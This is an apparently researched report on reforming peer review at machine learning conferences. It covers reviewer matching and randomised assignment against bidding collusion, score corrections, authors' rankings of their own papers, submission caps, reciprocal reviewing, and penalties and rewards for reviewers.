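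A conference unwilling to use invented papers could run only the survey and check whether reviewers who welcomed a real submission's conclusion scored it higher than its other reviewers did. Stelmakh and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for citations. The organisers would have to assign qualified reviewers with different views at random, since reviewers who bid on papers may choose those they expect to like. Few submissions each year take a clear side on a disputed question, so the conference might need several years of data.

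## Can better matching and scoring make decisions fairer?

Better matching and scoring can probably make decisions a little fairer, but conferences have tested few of the reforms on real decisions. The evidence is strongest for randomised matching. NeurIPS used it in 2024 to make collusion between authors and reviewers harder, and it lowered predicted match quality by only 2%. Corrections to scores mostly reduce noise and do little to remove a bias that all reviewers share.

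Several reforms target how reviewers turn their opinion of a paper into a number. Differences in how they do this can add both noise and bias.

| Reform | Main target | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised matching | Bias from collusion | Small loss of match quality; effect on collusion only simulated |
| Adjusting for lenient and harsh reviewers | Scale use | Small gains at best when reviewers read few papers |
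| One formula for weighing criteria | Scale use | Large discrepancies found at AAAI 2022; effect on decisions unknown |
| Authors' rankings of their own papers | Noise | Lower error in a 2023 survey; no results yet from use in 2026 |
| Separate criteria for types of contribution | Bias and scale use | Rules only |
| NeurIPS area-chair pilot | Noise and scale use | Rules only |
| Publishing acceptance rates by area and score | Hidden bias or scale use | Proposal only |

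### How software matches reviewers to papers

Matching software gives every possible pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score. The score combines the reviewer's bid on the paper with text similarity, which measures how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's earlier work. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe how NeurIPS converted bids, which ranged from "Very Low" to "Very High", into numbers and added them to the text scores.

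The software then looks for the set of reviewer-paper pairs with the highest total similarity, while giving every paper enough reviewers, keeping each reviewer within a load limit, and excluding conflicts of interest. NeurIPS counts family ties as conflicts, and a shared employer or co-written research article counts for three years.

The assignment with the highest total similarity may not give every paper its best reviewer. Suppose Rosa has a similarity of 0.9 with paper X and 0.8 with paper Y, Sam has 0.8 with X and 0.3 with Y, and each can review one paper. Giving X to Rosa leaves Y with Sam, for a total of 1.2. The software instead gives X to Sam and Y to Rosa, for a total of 1.6.

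Bids strongly influence which papers reviewers get. In 2024, some NeurIPS reviewers got papers with no measured similarity to their own work because they had bid "Very High", and nobody got a paper they had bid against. For reviewers who did not bid, the software used text similarity alone. People can still correct the assignments. For example, ICML (2026) let area chairs replace up to two reviewers per paper without special approval.

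### How reviewers abuse bidding

Reviewers can bid freely on the papers they want to review, and the conference cannot check whether their interest is real. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found reviewers on WhatsApp, Telegram and X openly recruiting strangers to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Conflict-of-interest rules do not catch these pairs because the two people have never worked together.

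Xing and Brian argue that such deals survive because authors see the reviews of their papers, conference deadlines come round every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who broke a promise. Otherwise, a selfish reviewer who has the partner's paper would take the favour and review honestly, since writing false praise takes effort, risks punishment, and does not change what the partner writes in return.

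In a simulated conference, collusion between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so the conference's overall statistics would not reveal it. The simulation shows how this harm could arise but does not measure how common it is.

Collusion detectors work poorly. Xing and Brian scored detectors from 0 to 1, combining the share of colluders found with the share of accusations that were correct. None scored above 0.32 when colluders hid their bids among honest ones, worked in rings and manipulated text similarity. Reviewers can manipulate similarity by choosing which publications to list, and authors by adding background sentences that resemble a particular reviewer's work.

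A conference can forbid two people from reviewing each other's papers, but three colluders can get around this rule by reviewing in a circle. NeurIPS relies partly on deterrence. It rejects all of a colluder's papers under consideration and may inform their employer and other conferences.

Matching rules also fail if people learn who is reviewing their papers. After reviewers' identities leaked at ICLR 2026, the conference restored the scores from before the rebuttal, froze discussion and gave every paper a new area chair.

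### Randomised assignment

Randomised assignment makes a dishonest bid less certain to succeed. The software gives each reviewer-paper pair a probability, up to a set limit, and then draws the assignment by lot. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed such a limit in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*. The NeurIPS 2024 version also spread the probabilities more evenly among suitable reviewers and added constraints to keep the lottery from introducing poor matches.

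| NeurIPS 2024 | Usual method | Randomised method |
|---|---|---|
| Total similarity, compared with the maximum | 100% | 98% |
| Highest probability of any pair | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average probability of a paper's likeliest reviewer | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pairs that could occur | 62,916 | 191,266 |

The limit lowered match quality only slightly, but it also gave little protection. A colluder could still have a 90% chance of getting the partner's paper. If the two assignments are drawn independently, both partners could get each other's papers up to 81% of the time. A limit of 0.5 would reduce that maximum to 25%, but stricter limits lower match quality more. Xing and Brian put the loss in the original 2020 work at 5% to 15%.

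These percentages measure similarity, which includes reviewers' bids as well as their expertise. A dishonest "Very High" bid raises the measured quality of a match, so breaking up a colluding pair counts as a loss. The real loss to honest authors may therefore be slightly smaller than the percentages indicate.

Randomisation may also undermine trust between colluders. Xing and Brian point out that when a reviewer does not get a partner's paper, the partner cannot tell whether the reviewer bid and lost the draw or never bid, and so cannot punish a broken promise.

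### Using the lottery to test other rules

The same lottery helps organisers find out how a different matching rule would have worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 60% of reviews to people who bid high and 40% to people whose work closely matches the paper. The bidders' average confidence in their reviews is 3.5 out of 5, and the others' is 4.0, for an overall average of 3.7. To estimate the effect of reversing the shares, the organisers give the reviews new weights:

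**0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 3.8**

A fixed assignment of reviewers to papers provides no evidence of what other reviewers would have written. Random assignment provides this evidence only for reviewer-paper pairs that had some chance of being selected, so it cannot be used to evaluate a completely different assignment rule.

Researchers applied this method to AAAI, a large AI conference, and to TPDP, a workshop on privacy. No reviewer-paper pair had a probability above 0.52 at AAAI or 0.5 at TPDP. The researchers judged quality by reviewers' self-reported expertise and confidence. At TPDP, limiting the probabilities reduced quality only marginally, which suggests that a conference could set a much stricter limit than NeurIPS did without losing much quality.

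Reviewers' confidence is a weak measure, however. At ACL 2023, reviewers who did not know the language a paper studied were slightly more likely to report high confidence. A better test would also check whether the reviews were accurate.

### Correcting for lenient and harsh reviewers

The simplest score correction estimates how far a reviewer usually scores above or below colleagues, then subtracts the difference. This can make scores less fair when the estimate is based on only a few papers.

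Suppose organisers want to correct a new score using the reviewer's four earlier reviews, about as many as each ICLR 2026 reviewer wrote. Suppose also, generously, that they know exactly how good those four papers were. The average gap between the reviewer's scores and the papers' quality contains the reviewer's leniency plus the average of four random errors. Cortes and Lawrence estimated variances of 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for random error at NeurIPS 2014. Averaging four errors leaves a variance of

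**1.27 ÷ 4 = 0.32**

Subtracting the whole gap would make the new score less accurate, because it would remove 0.24 of unwanted variance but add 0.32. The best correction subtracts only 43% of the gap, because leniency accounts for only 43% of the gap's variance. This correction reduces the unwanted variance by 7%, from 1.51 to 1.41. With forty earlier reviews the reduction would be 14%, and even with perfect knowledge of leniency it would be only 16%.

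In practice, organisers do not know the papers' quality, so they infer it from other reviewers' scores. A reviewer who happens to get four weak papers may look harsh as a result. Xu and colleagues, who studied how ICLR's research areas use scores differently, recommend using calibration profiles only where there is enough history, and adjusting for the papers each reviewer received. They suggest showing the profiles to area chairs to aid their judgment.

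Such profiles cannot correct for differences in harshness between research areas. If all the reviewers in an area are harsh and mostly review the same papers, each of them looks normal compared with the others.

Organisers can also ask reviewers to rank the papers they read, since a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can produce the same ranking. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, report promising early results from one such method. A ranking alone does not show whether a reviewer's top paper is excellent or just the best of a poor batch, so organisers need enough reviewers shared between batches to compare papers across them.

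### Correcting for different priorities

Reviewers can agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses but disagree about how much each should count. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty. A reviewer who weights the two equally recommends a 6, while one who gives soundness three-quarters of the weight recommends a 7.

*Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, by Gouk and Shah, describes how AAAI tried to correct for this in the final decision phase of its 2022 conference. Reviewers had marked each paper on eight criteria and given an overall recommendation. Software used all the reviews to learn one representative formula for turning the eight marks into a recommendation, then applied it to each reviewer's marks. The formula could not give a lower recommendation to a review with higher marks on every criterion.

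In 177 reviews, the new recommendation differed from the reviewer's by at least two points on a ten-point scale. The largest difference was seven points. The conference notified the committee members handling these reviews.

A notification is safer than an automatic correction. A reviewer may have found a fatal flaw that none of the eight criteria covered, or may have entered the wrong number. Gouk and Shah count the discrepancies but do not report whether the notifications changed or improved any decisions.

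The formula cannot correct priorities that most of the committee shares. If reviewers generally give too little weight to originality, the formula will do the same, and more consistently. It could help with a bias that mainly affects the overall recommendation, as in the Abramowitz experiment on politics. But it would pass on a bias that also affects the separate marks, as in Mahoney's experiment.

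### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers may miss, but authors asked to score their own work have a reason to exaggerate. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania proposed asking authors to rank their submissions instead. His method, the isotonic mechanism, changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them consistent with the author's ranking.

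Suppose an author ranks paper A above B and B above C, but the reviewers preferred B.

| Paper | Author's rank | Mean review score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The mechanism chooses adjusted scores *a*, *b* and *c* that minimise

**(5 − *a*)² + (6 − *b*)² + (4 − *c*)², with *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c***

Moving A from 5 and B from 6 to 5.5 gives a total squared change of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The total would be 1 if A were raised to 6, and 2 if the two scores were swapped. C is already below both, so its score stays the same. The author's ranking can raise A's score to match B's, but not to exceed it.

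The total also stays at 15. If reviewers mark down all of an author's papers equally because of a shared prejudice, the mechanism cannot restore the lost points. It can help if the prejudice affects only some of the papers, such as those on an unfashionable topic, and the author ranks them higher than the reviewers did.

### When honest ranking pays

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proved that authors do best on average by ranking honestly under three assumptions:

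1. The author knows the true order of the papers.
2. The random errors in the papers' scores all follow the same distribution.
3. The author wants the largest total benefit from the adjusted scores, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the point before it.

The third assumption matters because a false ranking makes the scores more equal. Suppose three papers have true qualities of 6, 5 and 4, and the reviewers make no errors. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while the reverse ranking turns them into 5, 5 and 5. The total is the same, but an author who hopes for a talk or an award would prefer one high score. Su argues that authors generally value high scores in this way, because a best-paper award brings far more attention than an ordinary acceptance.

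Many authors may simply want as many acceptances as possible, which violates the assumption. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su, 2023) shows how such an author could cheat. Suppose an author's three papers score 8, 5 and 5, and the conference accepts papers with at least 6. Ranking them honestly gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper last, the mechanism averages the scores to 6, and all three papers get in.

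Zhang and colleagues propose reviewing an author's papers in the order the author ranks them. In the simplest version, the conference reviews each later paper only if it accepts the one before it. Ranking a weak paper first could therefore keep stronger ones from being reviewed, so even an author who cares only about the number of acceptances has a reason to rank honestly. In simulations based on ICLR data, a more flexible version reduced reviewing work by about 20%. But the method would reject some papers unread, and one unlucky review could lead to the rejection of several good papers, so it seems hard to justify while reviews are so noisy.

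### The ICML 2023 results

ICML first collected rankings in 2023, after promising authors that the rankings would not affect decisions. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported receiving 1,342 rankings that covered 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other scores.

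Most papers have several authors, who may rank the same papers differently, so the researchers tried three ways of combining the rankings. The unadjusted scores had an average squared error of 2.57.

| Method | Squared error | Reduction | Does honest ranking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the scores for each author separately, then average | 1.97 | 23.5% | Not guaranteed |
| Use the longest ranking first, set those papers aside, and repeat | 2.02 | 21.3% | Yes, under certain conditions |
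| Adjust only within groups of papers that have authors in common | 2.07 | 19.4% | Yes, under certain conditions |

The comparison scores are also noisy, and no adjustment can remove their noise, so the true error fell by a larger percentage than the measured error. But the test started from a single review, while conferences average three or four per paper, which leaves less noise for the rankings to remove.

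Part of the improvement probably comes from averaging scores rather than from what authors know. For two papers of equal quality, a random ranking would reduce the expected squared error by a quarter, because it leaves the scores unchanged half the time and otherwise replaces both with their average, which has half the error variance. Comparing the authors' rankings with random ones would show how much their knowledge adds.

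Authors' rankings of their own papers add information beyond review scores. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest. Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* also reports that the highest-ranked papers received twice as many citations over 16 months as the lowest-ranked ones. The citation difference held among papers with similar review scores, though authors may promote their favourite papers more.

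Authors' rankings of their own papers might also help committees choose award winners, as *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) proposes. Authors had ranked three of the six papers that won awards at ICML 2023, and each was at the top of an author's list.

### How ICML used rankings in 2026

ICML 2026 was the first conference to use the rankings in its review process, but it did not replace any review scores with adjusted ones. The policy had five steps:

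1. After the submission deadline, the conference invited authors with several papers to rank them. Taking part was optional.
2. When the first reviews arrived, software calculated adjusted scores for each author who had submitted a ranking, then averaged them across a paper's authors.
3. It measured the difference between each paper's adjusted score and its mean review score, ignoring whether the difference was positive or negative.
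4. It sorted papers into a few categories by the size of the difference, and showed the category to area chairs and senior area chairs.
5. The area chair could recruit another reviewer, re-examine the existing reviews, or do neither.

In the example, the difference is 0.5 points for both A and B. Their area chairs would see the same category for both papers, but not that the author thought A was underrated and B overrated. Hiding the direction of the difference makes it harder for an area chair to favour a paper just because its author does.

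This cautious use also weakens the theoretical reason to expect honest rankings. Su's proof applies to authors who benefit from higher adjusted scores, but at ICML the rankings could only bring a paper extra scrutiny, which might help or hurt it. ICML also chose to average across authors, a method that had reduced error the most but does not guarantee that authors do best by being honest. In the 2023 survey, 59% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions.

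Rankings also favour prolific researchers, because longer rankings remove more noise. At ICML 2023, only 24% of authors had more than one submission, although 77% of papers had at least one such author. In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues tested a remedy that splits long lists by topic. For the two authors with 17 papers, the error rose from 1.00 to 1.35, still well below the 2.16 for their raw scores. For authors with two papers, it fell from 2.17 to 2.10. Overall, the split rankings still reduced error by about 21%.

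Senior authors might also favour a student who needs a publication, or researchers might favour papers on which they are first author. Su and colleagues were running a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 on the effect of ranking length and expected to report results later in the year, but none appear to be public yet.

### Do authors know which of their papers is best?

The mechanism depends on authors knowing how their own papers rank, and a survey at NeurIPS 2021 suggests they may not. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, asked authors to rank their submissions by scientific contribution. Pairs of co-authors who had written the same two papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

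If one of the papers is better, one of the two authors must be wrong in each of those disagreements. Authors in such pairs therefore get the order right at most five-sixths of the time on average, and less often if they sometimes both make the same mistake. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that there may be no objectively right answer. In that case, the ranking reflects the author's taste rather than an error in the reviews.

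Authors also greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. The median estimate was 70%, although the survey had told them that the recent rate was about 21%. This does not invalidate the rankings, because an author can overrate every paper and still put them in the right order.

Averaging across authors limits the harm when they disagree. Suppose A, B and C have a second author who agrees with the reviewers that B is best. That author's adjusted scores are the original 5, 6 and 4, so the averages become 5.25, 5.75 and 4. The difference between the adjusted and original scores for A and B shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 points, which makes both papers less likely to get extra attention. This seems right when authors dispute the rankings, and it supports ICML's decision to use rankings to direct attention rather than set scores.

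### Clearer criteria at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS tried to reduce disagreements by telling reviewers more clearly how to judge different papers. In 2026 authors chose one of five contribution types, and neither they nor the reviewers could change the choice later. The review form was the same for every type, but the NeurIPS guidelines changed the meaning of its criteria:

- General papers, expected to be the majority, followed the ordinary criteria.
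- Theory papers had to have sound proofs, but did not need experiments.
- Use-inspired papers had to address a real need outside the conference, and could use unusual datasets.
- Concept and feasibility papers could present ideas too large to validate in one paper, but those ideas had to be highly original.
- Negative results had to be surprising and to include an analysis of why something failed.

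The types are meant to reduce both differences in how reviewers use the rating scale and bias against unusual work. A reviewer who marks a theory paper down for having no experiments is breaking a written rule, which the authors and area chair can cite. The handbook also tells area chairs to counter bias against unfashionable subjects. But reviewers still decide what counts as "highly novel", and the demanding standards for the last two types could discourage researchers from submitting the risky papers those types are meant to help.

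Matching reviewers to types of work, as ACL did in 2023, may have more effect than instructions alone. Authors could pick whichever type seems easiest, so NeurIPS should check how often reviewers think authors chose the wrong type.

### The area-chair pilot

Area chairs also received new duties that year. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes the summary they write before the rebuttal as effectively a promise that authors don't need to worry about objections it leaves out. This could reduce noise by preventing late rejections over minor complaints. But it also gives the area chair more influence early on, and one who overlooks a serious flaw may find it awkward to raise later.

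NeurIPS also tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject, grouped senior area chairs in the same way, and planned discussions about each subject's standards before the submission deadline. An area chair who sees many similar papers can compare them more consistently. But someone who reads papers from only one subject cannot easily notice that its standards are harsher than those elsewhere. The arrangement may therefore reduce noise within a subject but leave bias between subjects in place or even strengthen it. The program chairs would have to look for such differences themselves.

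The pilot also penalises area chairs who neglect their work. NeurIPS introduced all these changes and the contribution types in the same year, so a simple comparison with 2025 could not show which of them made a difference. Giving single-subject batches to a random half of area chairs would have shown much more clearly what effect the batches had.

### Publishing acceptance rates by area and score

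Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score, with separate figures for soundness and contribution. Among ICLR papers with borderline scores between 4 and 6, the acceptance rate was 19% for graph contrastive learning and 54% for object-centric learning. Publishing these rates would not change any decision directly, but program chairs could use them to ask people in an area to explain their standards and to see whether a gap between areas shrinks after a rule change.

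The margins of error would often be wide. If an area has 50 papers near a given score and 30% of them are accepted, the 95% margin is about 13 percentage points either way. With 200 papers, it is about 6 points. Combining several years would give more precise figures, but only if the organisers allow for changes in what the scores mean.

Published rates also cannot show whether reviewers are biased or just use the scoring scale differently. Xu and colleagues suggest adding written criteria for each area and having reviewers from several areas score a few of the same papers. The shared scoring would be the more informative test because it would show directly whether one group gives the same papers lower marks than another. It would work best for neighbouring areas, since a specialist in theory may have no sound basis for scoring a paper on robotics.

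## Do submission limits and reviewer incentives help?

Submission limits have probably saved reviewers little work so far, and in simulations they don't improve the selection of papers. Requiring authors to review has worked better, and penalties can deal with reviewers who plainly neglect their duties. Rewarding good reviews is harder, because people judge reviews about as inconsistently as they judge papers. Ranking short summaries and drawing lots are more radical ideas, supported mainly by simulation and argument.

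### The overload argument

Most of these measures respond to a supposed vicious circle. More submissions force a conference to recruit less experienced reviewers, whose decisions are noisier. Noisier decisions give weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so authors submit more of them and resubmit rejected ones, which adds to the reviewing load. Jessica Hullman (2026) calls this the "review death spiral" in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*.

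There is good evidence that growth has stretched the supply of reviewers. The ICLR chairs point out that newcomers outnumber experts in a fast-growing field, though a stable field eventually has enough reviewers for its papers.

It is less clear that inexperience makes reviews worse. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, cite a study of NeurIPS 2020 in which area chairs rated reviewers recruited from the authors as highly as invited ones, and less experienced reviewers slightly higher than experienced ones. First-round scores at ICLR are less informative about a paper than they used to be, but up to 2025 this was because the papers' scores had moved closer together.

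The last step in the argument, that noisy reviewing leads to more resubmissions, is plausible but unproven. Researchers do resubmit rejected papers, and new committees accept some of them. Resubmitting a poor paper rarely works, however. In a simulation of NeurIPS by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper from the bottom half had a 5% chance of acceptance, so three attempts would succeed at most 14% of the time. A paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% had a 51% chance. Noise therefore leads to the rejection of many good papers, whose authors have good reason to try again. In their study of ICLR, Arbuzov and colleagues write that they believe the vicious circle exists but cannot show it without records of where rejected papers go next.

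Some researchers doubt that reviewing has got worse. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, acknowledge that rejected authors complain the loudest and that there is no good evidence of a decline, but argue that there is none of stable quality either. They call for a large survey.

### Reciprocal reviewing

For 2027, ICLR requires a qualified author of each submission to register to review at least three papers, and desk-rejects the submission if none does. Authors qualify if they have already published at one of the listed conferences or journals, and papers with no qualified author are exempt. Anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six papers, and may lose their own submissions if they don't finish in time. ICML had a similar rule in 2026, under which anyone on four or more submissions had to serve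 in peer review.

The rule is meant to make the supply of reviews grow with demand, but the minimum duties don't supply enough. Three papers that get three reviews each need nine in total, but one author can meet the requirement for all three papers by writing six. An author on twenty papers also owes six. Co-authors with several papers of their own supply some of the missing reviews.

The results are encouraging. ICLR's pool of reviewers roughly doubled in 2025, the first year of the rule, and reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. Those figures do not separate reviewers who were required to serve from volunteers, so some poor reviewing could have gone undetected.

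Co-authors bear much of the risk, since one person's failure to register can get their shared paper rejected. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* describes the problem in big laboratories, where people may not know about all the group's submissions and so cannot divide up the reviewing correctly. The rules had become so complicated that authors worried about desk rejection. CVPR, the computer vision conference, used a simpler rule in 2025 and required every qualified author to review. That spreads the work more widely and requires less coordination.

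### Caps on submissions

ICLR 2027 limits each author to twenty submissions, of which at most one may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. If anyone exceeds either limit, the organisers desk-reject papers at random until everyone complies. A co-author who broke no rule can therefore lose a paper because a colleague submitted too many.

The ICLR chairs wanted to discourage mass-produced papers and save reviewers' time for work likely to matter. They introduced the twenty-paper limit partly to stop newcomers from getting around the one-paper limit by adding an established researcher to many papers. They doubted that anyone could contribute meaningfully to twenty papers, but feared that a lower limit would hurt junior researchers whose supervisors expect to be co-authors.

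The twenty-paper limit affects almost nobody directly, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The one-paper limit affects more people. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing side, and about 40% of those, or about 8% of all submissions, had an author with several such papers. If the limit removed half of these, total submissions would fall by about 4%.

Arbuzov and colleagues got a similar figure when they simulated the one-paper limit along with two stricter ones. In their model, each author has an ability that partly predicts the quality of their papers, and authors can earn acceptances over three conferences.

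| Limit | Papers submitted | Expert hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | |
| ICLR's one-paper limit | 96% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author with a past acceptance | 90% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 76% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors make up 29% of the authors in the model, so both rules based on past acceptance affect them disproportionately. Those rules also select authors poorly, because acceptance was so noisy that authors with a past acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest. The two-paper limit saves the most work, but it assumes that authors rank their own papers more accurately than a reviewer would. That seems optimistic, since pairs of co-authors at NeurIPS 2021 disagreed a third of the time about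 which of their papers was better.

The simulation may make ICLR's rule look worse than it is, because it assumes newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else and leaves out low-effort papers, the rule's main target. Papers with no reviewer among their authors had a low acceptance rate at ICLR 2026. If that rate reflects their quality, the rule blocks weaker papers than the simulation suggests.

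The ICLR chairs admit that the limit will hurt researchers from other fields who have published elsewhere, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. The limit also encourages "gift authorship", in which a qualified reviewer is listed as an author of work they didn't do. The chairs are watching for this and ask people to report it.

The caps did not stop the growth. By November 2026, ICLR 2027 had 115% more papers under review than the previous conference, and about 14,000 more than the trend from 2023 to 2025 predicted. The rise might have been larger without the caps, but a limit per author cannot control total submissions when the number of authors keeps growing.

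Submissions to the preprint server arXiv also rose after it limited them. The newsletter *No. 028* (Torres, 2026) reports that arXiv received about 40,400 submissions in September 2026 and limited each submitter to two a month from October. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October.

### Penalties for late and negligent reviewers

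NeurIPS introduced two penalties in 2025, which Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, describe:

- Late reviews: reviewers who are also authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished their assigned reviews. Their co-authors cannot see them either. The worst offenders lose the first five days of the rebuttal period.
- Gross negligence: area chairs flag poor reviews, such as ones with only placeholder text, and the reviewer gets a chance to fix them. If serious problems remain and the program chairs confirm them, the conference may desk-reject the reviewer's own papers.

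The first penalty is mild, and the organisers can apply it without judging anyone's work. The second is severe, and co-authors who did nothing wrong share it. This gives them a reason to make sure their colleague does the reviews, but they may not know if the reviews are bad. Neither penalty affects a reviewer who has submitted no papers.

NeurIPS rejected papers over reviewers' gross negligence in 11 cases in 2025, and CVPR had rejected 19 papers that year under a similar rule. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers, so the penalty affected very few of them. It may have deterred negligence, or area chairs may have reported only the most blatant cases. NeurIPS later called the scheme a successful pilot and extended it to area chairs, whose sanctions may include a ban from future conferences. It has not published figures on whether reviews became more punctual or thorough.

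ICLR threatens to desk-reject papers by authors who don't finish their reviews, which also affects their co-authors. After the 2026 conference, as in past years, it also decided to drop people from the reviewer pool if their reviews had repeatedly been flagged as poor. This penalty falls only on the reviewer, but some reviewers might be glad to be excused.

### Did NeurIPS 2025 limit the number of accepted papers?

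Some researchers suspected that NeurIPS 2025 had rejected papers that met its standard because the venue lacked room. The program chairs said they had monitored space and told senior area chairs about the constraint. They accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and said space "played a negligible role compared to scientific merit".

According to this account, no quota forced rejections at the final stage, but senior area chairs who knew about the constraint may have been stricter from the start. The acceptance rate of 24.5% was close to that of previous years, which could reflect either a steady standard or an informal target.

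The chairs also confirmed that they had rejected some highly rated papers because an area chair raised a serious fault after the rebuttal. Authors asked why they could not answer the new objection, and the chairs replied that giving everyone a fair chance to respond would add weeks to a fixed schedule. The 11 negligence cases were also late reversals, and the chairs could not tell the area chairs the reason. An author whose paper was rejected after good reviews might easily have blamed a quota.

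A deliberate quota would have mixed effects. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 simulation in which a higher acceptance bar reduced the reviewing load, most of which came from borderline papers that authors kept resubmitting. But a stricter conference is more arbitrary. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, cutting acceptances from 25% to 10% of submissions reduced the share of deserving papers accepted from 63% to 51%. The cut did not reduce reviewing at that conference, since every paper still got three reviews.

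### Should authors rate their reviews?

Kim and colleagues think that reviewers neglect their work because a bad review costs them nothing and a good one earns them little. They propose releasing each review in two parts:

1. Authors first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions.
2. They rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and how constructive the questions are.
3. They then see the weaknesses and the scores, and can no longer change their ratings.
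4. The area chair sees these ratings, along with the reviewer's average across several papers.

The ratings would help decide who gets a digital badge for being in the top 10% or 30% of reviewers. Reviewers with persistently low ratings could face restrictions on reviewing or submitting. Kim and colleagues also propose a permanent record of each person's reviewing and an "impact score" based on the later success of the papers they reviewed.

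Ten of fourteen major AI conferences named their outstanding reviewers in 2024, but only four offered anything of material value, usually free registration. ICML planned to reward its top 10% of reviewers that year but had to choose a smaller group because it lacked the money. Badges cost less, but the evidence that they work comes from education, where one study found that students who could earn them wrote richer comments on discussion boards.

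Such a system needs people to recognise a good review. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues tested whether they can. They lengthened ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any content, for example by copying in the paper's abstract and repeating the summary. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled those papers to rate either the original or the padded version.

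The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale, against 3.73 for the originals. Evaluators even rated the padded versions higher for understanding the paper. Padding most increased the rating for covering the required points, by 0.83 on a five-point scale. A reward based on such ratings would encourage padding. Kim and colleagues propose a length limit, which would restrict it.

Authors' ratings are also biased. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable, that the same author had rated for the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them about equally. Authors gave the favourable reviews an average of 4.65 and the unfavourable ones 3.24. Some of this gap may be justified, since authors know their papers best and may spot mistakes that others miss, but it is too large to ignore. These ratings had no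 consequences, and authors might be less fair if their ratings mattered.

Releasing reviews in two parts is a sensible response, because authors would rate the reviewer before seeing the score. They could often guess the score, though, from a short list of strengths or a sceptical question. They would also rate only the favourable half of the review, so a reviewer would gain by praising the paper at length and would get no credit for finding an error in a proof.

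Even unbiased ratings would be noisy. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that for every unit of variance in the quality of reviews, an author's rating adds 0.78 for that author's leniency and 1.47 for random error. Suppose a reviewer writes four equally good reviews, and one author of each paper rates them. The share of the average rating's variance that reflects the reviewer is then

**1 ÷ (1 + (0.78 + 1.47) ÷ 4) = 0.64**

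If scores follow a bell curve, only about 56% of the badges meant for the top tenth of reviewers would go to reviewers in that group. The real figure would probably be lower, because the quality of a person's reviews varies from paper to paper. A badge might still motivate reviewers, but it would be weak evidence for choosing area chairs, which is a use Kim and colleagues suggest.

The impact score looks worse because it treats a reviewer like an author of the papers they reviewed, so someone who tried to reject a famous paper would apparently get credit for it. Reviewers would also have a reason to bid on papers by well-known authors, which attract citations anyway. Penalties for missing or empty reviews are easier to defend than any of these rewards, because an area chair can spot such reviews immediately.

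### Many short judgments before full reviews

Arbuzov and colleagues propose instead to change how a conference uses its reviewing time. Software would draft a summary of each paper under four fixed headings (the problem, the idea, the result and the evidence). The paper's authors would correct the summary and name one of themselves as a reader. Readers would rank sets of ten random summaries from best to worst, and twenty different readers would judge each paper's summary. Only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews, which would check whether the paper supports the claims in its summary. The final ranking would combine the results of both stages.

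For every 1,000 submissions, the work would be as follows.

| Stage | Papers in | Papers kept | Human work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check for basic soundness | 1,000 | 800 | None | 0 |
| Ranking of summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 sets of ten, one hour each | 1,600 |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews, two hours each | 1,800 |

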